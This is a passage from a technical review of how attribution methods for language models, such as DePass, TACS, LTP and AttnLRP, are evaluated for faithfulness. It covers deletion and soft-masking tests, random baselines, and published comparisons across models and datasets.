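Hong and colleagues used this to find the words in a prompt that mislead a model. In CounterFact, they placed a false statement before a question, for example that someone's mother tongue is French when it is Korean. They then masked part of the prompt and checked whether the model answered correctly.

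The DePass paper compares DePass with TACS (truth-aware context selection), a 2024 method that masks the tokens a truthfulness probe flags. The two methods can choose different tokens because attention moves information between tokens. If the prompt contains a false name, the probe may flag a later token whose state contains information copied from that name. TACS would mask the later token and could leave the name in place, while DePass tries to trace the probe's reading back to the name.

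Both methods used the same probes to predict the probability that each token was untruthful, averaged it over all layers from layer 10 onwards, and flagged the token if the average exceeded 0.5. TACS then masked the flagged tokens. DePass divided the readings of the flagged tokens among the input tokens, averaged the results, and masked the same number of tokens, starting with those that contributed most to the untruthful reading.

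The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact.

| Model | No false statement | False statement | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 60.68 | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
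| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |

DePass did better than TACS with all six models. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the false statement lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points. DePass recovered 33 of those points, and TACS recovered 16.

Hong and colleagues tested four conditions: no false statement, the false statement alone, TACS and DePass. None of them masked random tokens, so the results don't show how much of the improvement random masking would also produce. If the false name is a single token, masking it undoes all the harm, and masking anything else has no effect, then a random mask over half of the prompt would undo half of the harm on average. By this rough calculation, a random mask for Llama-2-7b-chat would have to cover 33% of the prompt to match TACS and 70% to match DePass. Across the six models, the figures range from 15% to 53% for TACS and from 54% to 98% for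 DePass.

Whether either method beat chance therefore depends on how much of each prompt it masked. Hong and colleagues describe the masked tokens as 30% of the misleading ones, which does not give their share of the whole prompt. Both methods masked the same number of tokens, so DePass chose better tokens than TACS here, but its lead over a random choice is unknown. The calculation is also crude. Random masking might work better than it predicts if masking part of a two-token name is enough to stop the model from copying it, but could work worse if it masks words in the question. Testing a random mask with the same number of tokens per prompt would show whether either method beat chance, with little extra work.

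On TruthfulQA, DePass beat TACS by 2 to 5 points with the four Llama models, but TACS did better with both Qwen2 models, by 60.10% to 51.90% with the 1.5-billion-parameter version and by 68.42% to 64.87% with the 7-billion one. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the false statement reduced accuracy from 66.10% to 33.05%. TACS raised it to 43.57% and DePass to 46.51%, both still below the 50% expected from guessing, since each question had two possible answers. Misleading statements in TruthfulQA are often whole misconceptions rather than one wrong name, so masking a few words may leave the meaning intact.

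Both methods also depend on probes that the researchers trained and tested on the last token of each prompt but then used to judge every token. The accuracies above 90% apply only to the last token. A state in the middle of a sentence may differ from one at the end in ways unrelated to truth, so a probe could flag the wrong token. DePass would then trace a meaningless reading, even if it divided that reading exactly.

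Like the experiment that separated language from meaning, this use of DePass requires training, because the probe that supplies the direction to trace is trained on labelled true and false statements. Without a probe, one could apply DePass to the model's answer and mask the tokens that contribute most to the answer's logit. Comparing the two methods with the same number of masked tokens would show whether the truthfulness probe adds anything beyond what can be learned from the output.

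## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Hong and colleagues tested whether an attribution is useful by masking the words that DePass had flagged and checking whether the model's answers improved. Most tests of faithfulness are more direct. They remove the highest-scored tokens, rerun the model and measure how far the model's score for the target falls.

### Three deletion tests on one prompt

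Suppose an attribution for "The capital of France is" ranks the tokens in the order "France", "capital", "is", "of", "The". The target is the probability of "Paris". The probabilities below are invented.

| Tokens removed | Highest-scored first | Lowest-scored first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

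Comprehensiveness is the fall in the target when the top k tokens are missing:

comprehensiveness = f(whole prompt) − f(prompt without the top k)

For k = 2 this is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A high value means that the model needed those tokens.

Sufficiency is the fall when only the top k tokens remain:

sufficiency = f(whole prompt) − f(top k only)

Keeping only "France" and "capital" is the same as removing the three lowest-scored tokens, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A lower sufficiency value is better.

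The area between the two deletion curves covers every k at once. With n tokens, it is the sum of the gaps between the columns divided by n:

area = (0.55 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.39

The area combines the other two tests, since subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness for each k from 1 to 4 and adding the differences also gives 1.95. Random rankings have an average area of 0, and reversing this ranking would give −0.39.

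Randomly chosen tokens do not necessarily score zero on comprehensiveness or sufficiency. For example, if removing two random tokens lowered the probability by 0.55 on average, the attribution's comprehensiveness of 0.80 would be only 0.25 better than random.

Published versions of these tests calculate scores differently. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the model's prediction changes and ignores changes in probability that don't change the prediction. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the response is preserved, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. Readers need to check whether high or low scores are better in each paper before comparing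 results.

### Other formulas, and why they disagree

Other tests compare the same kinds of runs in different ways. Some also use the size of the scores, summing those of the removed tokens to predict how far the target will fall.

| Test | Calculation | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Average over k of f(whole prompt) − f(without the top k) | Higher |
| Insertion | Average over k of f(top k only) | Higher |
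| Infidelity | Average of (predicted fall − actual fall)² over random changes | Lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation of predicted and actual falls over random groups of one size | Higher |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Average change in f after adding noise to the top k | Higher |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Average change in f after adding noise to everything else | Lower |

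Infidelity also works for changes other than removal. If I is the change subtracted from the input and φ the list of scores, the formula is

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which three of these tests each rank a different attribution highest. The example is a function of four inputs that equals 20 when all are on. Switching off each input alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, using the top two inputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

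| Scores for the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The top row shows the exact leave-one-out scores. They get a perfect infidelity score because the random changes in this example also switch off one input at a time, but they come last on the other two tests because the function depends on combinations of inputs.

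Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements come from different claims about the model, and that more accurate measurement would not remove them. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the model needed certain words, sufficiency tests the claim that those words were enough, and infidelity suits a claim about how much the output would change. This is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the results.

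A method that scores tokens by blanking them out should have an advantage when the faithfulness test also blanks out tokens.

### Inputs the model never saw in training

In all of these tests, as in leave-one-out, the target may fall merely because the altered text is unnatural. For example, keeping only the top two tokens of the France prompt leaves "capital France".

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. For masking, the model must have seen masked contexts during training.

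Few ordinary language models meet this condition. One remedy, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing it. But the results apply to the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different words than the original model does.

Researchers who don't change the model must choose a way to remove text, often called an operator. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. No operator is neutral, so a result obtained with only one may depend on which one was used.

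### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan proposed soft masking in 2024 as a gentler alternative. It requires scores between 0 and 1, and keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score s_i. Otherwise it sets the embedding to zero. The test then compares the next-token distributions P and P′ before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, P′) = √(½ Σ_w (√P(w) − √P′(w))²)

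Let H_0 be the distance when every embedding is zero, H_keep the distance when tokens survive with probability s_i, and H_remove the distance when they survive with probability 1 − s_i. Then

soft sufficiency = max(0, H_0 − H_keep) / H_0

soft comprehensiveness = H_remove / H_0

High values are good for both. The sufficiency test is flawed because a method can do well by giving every token a high score. The expected number of surviving tokens is the sum of the scores, so most of the prompt survives and the output hardly changes.

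In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured this on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods.

The bias was less clear in the comprehensiveness results. That test removes more words when scores are higher, which should also improve the result, but random scores and integrated gradients both got 0.005.

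Huang and Chan's correction fixes the expected share of words kept. They choose a target share π and raise every score to a power α, so that

(1/n) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 1.14, the average number of tokens the mask keeps. Raising each score to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the mask now keeps an average of 2 tokens, or 40%. Another method's scores would need a different α to reach 40%. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares of kept tokens from 5% to 95%, with 15 random masks at each share, and report the area under the resulting curve.

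The correction preserves the order of the tokens but changes the gaps between their scores, so the test no longer evaluates the sizes of the original scores. Methods that produce negative scores, such as DePass, also need their scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 first, and the choice of rescaling can affect the result.

With the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency in both models tested, as they should. But on soft comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods in one model and two in the other. Either those methods are poor or the test can't distinguish them from random scores.

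The averages can also be misleading. One model's soft comprehensiveness ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, but did not exceed 0.82 on any other dataset, so BoolQ dominated that model's average. A value above 1 means that masking part of the prompt changed the output more than blanking all of it, which suggests that zeroed embeddings are unnatural inputs.

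Ordinary deletion can have the same bias if explanations cover different numbers of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids this bias by removing the same number of distinct tokens for every type of explanation and comparing the explanations with random selections of the same size.

### Recomputed or fixed attention

After masking, the model normally computes new attention weights. Huang and Chan also ran their test with the weights fixed at their values from the original prompt. The normalisation divisors and neuron activations could still change.

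In the routing example, setting Q to zero lowers the logit from 9 to 5 if attention is recomputed. If attention is held fixed, the weight on B stays at 0.9 and the logit stays at 9. DePass gives Q a score of 0, which is correct for fixed attention but misses the 4-point drop when attention is recomputed.

A test that holds attention fixed favours methods that freeze attention, because both treat attention as constant. If the test also fixed the divisors and neuron ratios, LRP with frozen attention would pass it perfectly by construction.

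Huang and Chan's results support this only in part. Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero, is the closest of their methods to freezing attention. Fixing the attention weights raised its rank on soft comprehensiveness from seventh to first of eight in one model, but lowered it from third to a tie for fifth in the other.

Recomputed attention is the better default, unless the question is only where an answer's content came from.

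### Tests with a known answer

Another kind of test avoids deletion by using tasks where researchers think they know which word matters. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. A faithful attribution for logit(are) − logit(is) should give "keys" the most credit.

Arras and colleagues built a test of this kind from about 29,000 natural sentences, using a parser to find each verb's subject. They scored attributions in four ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method assigns 0.5 to "The", 2 to "keys", −1 to "to", 0 to "the" and 2.5 to "cabinet":

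| Measure | Result here |
|---|---|
| Is the subject among the top two tokens? | 1 (yes) |
| 1 divided by the subject's rank | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Subject's share of all positive credit | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Share of tokens with the right sign (positive only for the subject) | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The last measure proved unsuitable. Most methods scored below the 0.5 that random scores achieve, probably because words other than the subject can legitimately support the right verb form. The other measures also need to be compared with random scores, which put the subject in the top two 28% of the time for GPT-2 and 8% for BERT, whose tokenizer produces longer inputs.

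Errors in the reference answers can matter as much as the choice of measure. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit averaged about 0.60 on the rank measure for GPT-2 small in that benchmark, while Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with corrected subjects.

A deeper objection is that grammar determines the right verb, but not how the model finds it. If the model relies partly on "cabinet", a faithful attribution should give that word some credit, but will score lower on the test for doing so. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) found this kind of influence in LSTMs, an older type of language model. A noun between the subject and the verb contributed to the correct verb form when it had the same number as the subject, even though it is grammatically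 irrelevant.

Hao (2020), however, found in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* that LSTMs chose the right verb more reliably in the types of sentence where subjects received higher attribution scores than other words. The subject is therefore a good guess at what a successful model uses, especially if the test includes only correct predictions, as Arras and colleagues' test does. But the model may have relied on other words in any single sentence.

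*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) uses a less demanding test. It checks only whether the subject scores higher for the matching verb form than for the other one, without comparing the subject with other words. For example, "keys" should support "are" more than "is", even if "cabinet" also has some influence. This test still relies on human intuition about the right answer.

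Researchers can get a firmer answer by building the task themselves. They can train a model on data in which one planted word determines the label, then check that changing the word changes the prediction. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead uses a setting in which no word or position should indicate the label. If a method still consistently favours certain words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method. A method that passes such tests may still fail on a model trained on ordinary text.

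Knowing the function doesn't guarantee a single correct attribution either. In the redundancy example, the whole function is visible, yet scores of 0 and 0.5 are both defensible. A known-answer test should therefore use cases where one word is both necessary and sufficient for the output.

### ICE: comparing an explanation with chance

Removing the parts marked as important may have a large effect, but one no larger than removing random parts. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example from a test that removed steps of a model's written reasoning. The steps marked as important had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but they beat random steps only 19% of the time, because removing almost any steps would have changed the answer.

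ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) makes this comparison systematically. For a prompt x, it keeps the top 20% of tokens, r, and applies an operator to the rest. It then calculates how much of the original prediction remains:

retention = (f(r kept) − f(empty)) / (f(x) − f(empty))

Here f(empty) is the score for the same instructions with no text to classify. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and the p-value is

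p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty review gives 0.50. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. If this is higher than the retention of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92% and p is 5/51, or 0.098.

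They then replace the other words with random tokens from other reviews, an operator they call retrieval infill. The score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The explanation and the model are the same, so the difference must come from the operator.

The researchers repeated the comparison with seven language models and four English datasets, using attention weights as the explanation. They treated a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 results across that threshold. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another), the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. For Llama 3.1 on film reviews, it rose from 52.5% to 75.3%.

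Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deletion is especially harmful to long reviews because it leaves only fragments, while infill preserves the length. But infill doesn't produce natural text either. Their example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". Agreement between the two methods is therefore stronger evidence than a good result with either one, though both could share a bias.

With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had win rates below 50%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful", or worse than random. Nine of these were between 45% and 50%, too close to chance to support that label. The test also counts ties as losses. If two words are kept from a five-word text, a random set matches the explanation's choice one time in ten, so a random explanation would win less than half the time. Counting a tie as half a win would fix this.

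ICE adjusts its p-values for the number of prompts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 10% of the significant results. With 50 random sets, p can't be lower than 1/51, so across 500 prompts the procedure finds either no significant results or at least 99. With 100 random sets, it finds either none or at least 50. Finding none therefore doesn't mean that no explanation beat chance. The 50-prompt minimum may explain why the paper's BERT tests, which used 100 sets, found significant results for either 0% of prompts or at least 11.4%.

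ICE tests only sufficiency, because it keeps the top tokens and alters the rest. An explanation could do well while missing other words that the model needed.

### A minimum protocol

A basic test should compare the attribution with random rankings of the tokens. For each prompt, the user draws at least 50 random sets with as many tokens as the attribution selects. The user then removes each set (to measure comprehensiveness) or keeps only that set (to measure sufficiency), and reports how often the attribution's set scores better than the random sets. Testing each of hundreds of prompts for significance takes many more random sets. Reporting both comprehensiveness and sufficiency shows whether the selected tokens were necessary, enough on their own, or both.

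The user should then repeat the test with a second way of removing text, such as replacing it instead of deleting it, and let attention recompute both times. Reporting the two results separately is better than averaging them, because an average would hide a gap like 86.4% versus 42.6%. If the attribution beats chance with only one of the two removal methods, the test is inconclusive.

The next test repeats the attribution on a matched prompt that leaves out the task. For "The capital of France is", this could be "The climate of France is", with the logit of "Paris" still as the target. If "France" scores as high as before, its score may reflect a general association with "Paris" more than its role in identifying the capital.

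The final test is to predict what will happen when the top-scored part is changed, then change it. If "France" has the highest score, replacing it with "Italy" should lower the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome". For an attention head, the equivalent is activation patching with the matched prompt. If nothing changes, the attribution may be wrong, or another part may be acting as a backup. Changing the two highest-scored parts together can reveal a backup if the attribution ranked it second.

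## What direct comparisons of the methods have found

Each of the main comparisons covers only some of the methods. The two studies that ranked tokens with DePass left out AttnLRP and leave-one-out, while Arras and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested AttnLRP without DePass. These studies are linked only by other methods that several of them tested, such as input×gradient, attention weights and Information Flow Routes. The studies also used different tests, so their scores are not on the same scale.

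### DePass against gradients and attention weights

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on the factual prompts of Known_1000 and on the name task. They deleted a growing share of the tokens and ran the model on the rest. They compared DePass with input×gradient, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over several baselines) and three rankings based on attention: the last layer's weights, mean weights and attention rollout.

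With Llama-2-13b-chat, DePass had clearly better comprehensiveness than the other methods on both datasets. Sufficiency was similar for all the methods, though slightly better for the attention-based ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that most methods find the few tokens the answer needs, and that attention-based methods also preserve more of the sentence's structure. They report similar results for five other Llama and Qwen models, but they published all of these results only as curves, so DePass's lead is hard to quantify.

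The comparison measured the absolute change in probability, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0. A ranking can therefore score higher on comprehensiveness by putting first the tokens that lowered the answer's probability. The comparison also had no random ranking, and it omitted leave-one-out, which would have needed only a handful of extra runs for a prompt as short as "Audible.com is owned by".

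Relevance propagation (LRP) was also missing, but Hong and colleagues tested something close to it in another experiment. Their linear-weighted sharing rule corresponds to LRP with frozen attention, and it did worse than the softmax rule on Known_1000. This suggests that DePass ranks tokens better than that version of LRP on short factual prompts. The result doesn't show how DePass compares with AttnLRP, which also assigns relevance to queries and keys.

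### Similar tests, different winner

In March 2026, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with DePass, integrated gradients and several other methods. They set embeddings to zero instead of deleting tokens. Their "recovery" score is the target's probability when only the top-scored tokens remain, averaged over many cutoffs, and "disruption" is the probability when those tokens are missing. The total is recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual prompts, questions about a passage (SQuAD v2.0) and film reviews (IMDb):

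| Method | Known_1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient saliency | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input×gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
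| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |

On Known_1000 the random ranking scored 8.56, so a method has to beat that score, not zero, and input×gradient barely did.

LTP led on all three datasets. Jantsch and colleagues think it did well on reviews because it credits both the information attention moves and the attention pattern, which lets it add up evidence spread over many words. DePass failed badly on reviews, where keeping only its top tokens preserved less of the probability than keeping random ones (69.65 against 85.93). Its total was also negative with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The softmax floor, which spreads credit over inactive tokens, could be responsible, though DePass should then have failed on SQuAD too, where passages are usually longer than these reviews of 200 to 500 characters.

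The researchers repeated the test with five more models, though not always on every dataset, for a total of 12 combinations of model and dataset. LTP came first in 10. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B on Known_1000, where DePass beat it by 20.50 to 15.83, and Llama-2-7B-Chat on IMDb, where mean attention beat it by 31.85 to 26.32. Integrated gradients beat DePass in 7 of the 12, so neither was consistently better. With Qwen2.5-32B on Known_1000, both did worse than random.

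Mean attention did surprisingly well, beating integrated gradients in 11 of the 12 combinations and DePass in 9. On SQuAD it came close to LTP, probably because the answer is one or two words from the passage and attention heads at the last position attend to those words. But attention weights are the same for every target, so a high score in this test does not mean they can explain why the model produced one answer rather than another.

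The two studies both tested Llama-2-7b-chat on Known_1000, but they contradict each other on how DePass compares with attention. Hong and colleagues found that DePass had the best comprehensiveness. Jantsch and colleagues found that it did worse than attention, because removing the top tokens left more probability with DePass (7.55) than with last-layer attention (6.53) or mean attention (5.97).

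Deleting tokens may give different results from zeroing their embeddings. The start marker is another possible cause. In Hong and colleagues' scores for "The capital of France is", the attention-based methods give this marker about twice the weight of any other token. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens from removal, but if Hong and colleagues included the marker, the attention-based methods would have wasted their first removal on it.

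### A method that ignores the target nearly wins

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with three rivals on 300 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text, using GPT-2 small. They zeroed embeddings and measured the area between the two deletion curves:

| Method | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
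| LRP with frozen attention | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes gives the same scores whichever target token is being explained, yet it finished only 0.001 behind the best method. The choice of sentences probably helped it. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences where the model's top next token was a content word with a probability of at least 0.1, and used that token as the target. When a model strongly favours one token, much of the information reaching the last position supports that token, so a general map of where information travels looks much like an explanation of the prediction.

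A second target for the same prompt exposes the difference. Chen and colleagues used the name task's control prompts, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a drink to". They measured how much credit "Carol" received when the target was "Carol" and when it was "Bob", each compared with "Alice". The scores are percentages of all positive credit:

| Method | Credit to "Carol" for "Carol" | Credit to "Carol" for "Bob" |
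|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 73.9 | 2.5 |

UNPACK did best on the deletion test but separated the two targets by only 15 points, compared with 59 for AttnLRP and 71 for LRP with frozen attention. The small gap fits UNPACK's design, which uses the target's direction only in its first step. Nobody knows how large the gap should be, so these figures cannot be used to rank the three methods, but they show that a deletion test with one target per prompt can miss a large difference between methods.

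The strong result for Information Flow Routes did not hold on other data. In Jantsch and colleagues' test on Known_1000, the method scored below random with all six models, including GPT-2 Large. Chen and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which may explain part of the difference.

They also found that whether AttnLRP works at all can depend on the target. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100. When they used the raw logit as the target, the relevance scores had to add up to a large negative number, which reversed the ranking. AttnLRP then had a positive area on only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from the target raised this to 99%.

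### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues' subject–verb test produced these mean reciprocal ranks (1 if the subject always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second):

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 | – | – |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
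| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.580 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 | 0.718 | 0.551 |
| Input×gradient | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 | 0.316 | 0.249 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The best method depends on the model family. AttnLRP performs clearly best on Llama, while ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 even though it does not trace MLP outputs back to tokens. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes. GPT-2's large negative logits are not the cause, because they cancel in the logit differences used in the comparison.

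The marker at the start of the text may partly explain the results for Llama. ALTI-Logit gave this marker a lot of credit in the example sentences that Arras and colleagues showed for Llama-3.2-1B. Whenever the marker ranks first, the subject can score at most 0.5.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject highest, but LRP with frozen attention gave the subject a slightly larger share of the positive credit (0.367 against 0.342). Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because it requires choosing settings such as the baseline, and a user without a known answer has nothing to tune them against.

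### Heads and neurons

DePass also did better than attribution patching when Hong and colleagues used both to score attention heads and neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat. They used the name task and CounterFact, kept only examples the model answered correctly, and switched off components by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off DePass's top-ranked components reduced accuracy more sharply, and switching off its lowest-ranked ones reduced it less. They report the same pattern for heads in four other models and for neurons in two. These results, too, are presented as curves without numerical scores.

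Attribution patching in this test multiplied each activation by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. This matched the intervention used in the test, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The comparison did not include AtP\*, which corrects errors for queries and keys, or the measured effect of switching off each component separately.

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on heads and neurons but did not include DePass. On Known_1000 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP had a total of 123.50, a simple ranking of heads by the size of their activations had 92.77, and attribution patching had 81.39. On the name task, the simple ranking scored highest at 92.92, followed by LTP at 86.87 and attribution patching at 84.39. Removing the top components left less than 1% of the probability under every method except the random ranking, so nearly all the differences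 in the totals come from recovery.

A total above 100 means a partly restored model gave the right token more probability than the complete model did. This happens when the ranking leaves out components that work against the answer. In the name task, restoring a tiny fraction of the components, in LTP's order, raised the probability to more than 140% of its original value. The probability fell again as the opposing components returned. A high total therefore shows a method is good at finding components that support the answer, but those components may not reproduce the whole model's behaviour.

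Across six models and both tasks, LTP beat attribution patching in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both losses were on GPT-2 Large, the only one of the six models without gated neurons. On that model, attribution patching scored 230.65 to LTP's 191.11 on Known_1000 and 142.03 to 112.31 on the name task.

### When every method keeps the same amount of text

Huang and Chan used soft masking, with the correction that makes every method keep the same average share of words. They tested eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. One of the eight is their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a measure of how well each token's key matches the query at the last position.

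Seven of the eight methods did about equally well on sufficiency, and all seven did better than random scores. In one model, they averaged between 0.487 and 0.505, against 0.427 for random scores. In the other, they averaged between 0.454 and 0.467, against 0.365. The eighth method, ReAGent, which uses a second language model to propose replacement words, fell between random scores and the other seven in both models.

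Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, 0.919 in the first and 0.520 in the second. The first figure comes largely from BoolQ. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550 in the first model and ranked fourth, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), last-layer attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552), which is related to relevance propagation and compares activations with those for a baseline. In the second model, all eight methods and random scores averaged between 0.490 and 0.520, and random scores had the best comprehensiveness on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences.

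The results also depended on how many words the mask kept. On SST2 with Llama, most methods had better sufficiency than random scores only when the mask kept about 50% to 65% of the words. On comprehensiveness, some methods beat random scores only from about 60%. An explanation that highlights five words in a long sentence keeps a much smaller share, and at that level the methods had no clear advantage over random scores. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the model needed more context to do the task.

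### Wrong answers and long responses

Most of these tests use prompts that the model answers correctly. In April 2026, Tan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to nearly 200 wrong answers from four benchmarks. They chose AttnLRP because of its earlier results on faithfulness, then checked the scores for signs of what had gone wrong.

Given an IFEval prompt for a travel plan without commas, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. AttnLRP showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, as it should have. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word counted strongly against it. Most failures in following instructions, coding and using software tools had a visible sign of this kind, most often too little weight on a relevant word.

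For many failures in mathematics, the researchers found no visible sign of the error, even after tracing relevance through the layers. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had calculated that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Scores for words or whole hidden states are too coarse to show where such a calculation went wrong.

Two of the researchers judged what counted as a sensible sign in the scores, so finding one is partly a test of whether the scores look plausible. Stronger support comes from an intervention in which masking about two of the top-scored tokens, on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error. This result is more impressive for longer prompts, since masking two random tokens would rarely matter in a GAIA2 prompt, which averages 12,374 tokens, but could matter more often in an IFEval prompt, which averages 54.

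Tan and colleagues explained a single wrong token at a time. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) found that in long responses, attributing each generated word only to the prompt misses the influence that passes through earlier generated words. Its method, CAGE, traces that influence back through those words.

For example, suppose a model writes "Paris" and later "Seine". If "France" in the prompt supplies 20% of the credit for "Seine" directly, "Paris" supplies the other 80%, and "France" supplies 60% of the credit for "Paris", then the total for "France" is

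0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

An attribution that counts only the direct link would give it 0.2. The accuracy of the larger figure depends on the separate scores that go into it, because an error in the credit for "Paris" also changes the result for "Seine".

### Where the results agree

The studies fairly consistently support methods that credit tokens for influencing attention. The cleanest evidence comes from Jantsch and colleagues, who varied the weight of the value route in LTP and kept the rest of the method the same. On film reviews, putting all the weight on values, which amounts to freezing attention, gave a total of 28.37, compared with 38.26 when half the weight went to queries and keys. (LTP scored higher in this experiment than in the main test.) For heads and neurons in the name task, the same two settings gave totals of 29.14 and 87.74. Ignoring the value route was much worse on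 reviews, giving a total of 6.78.

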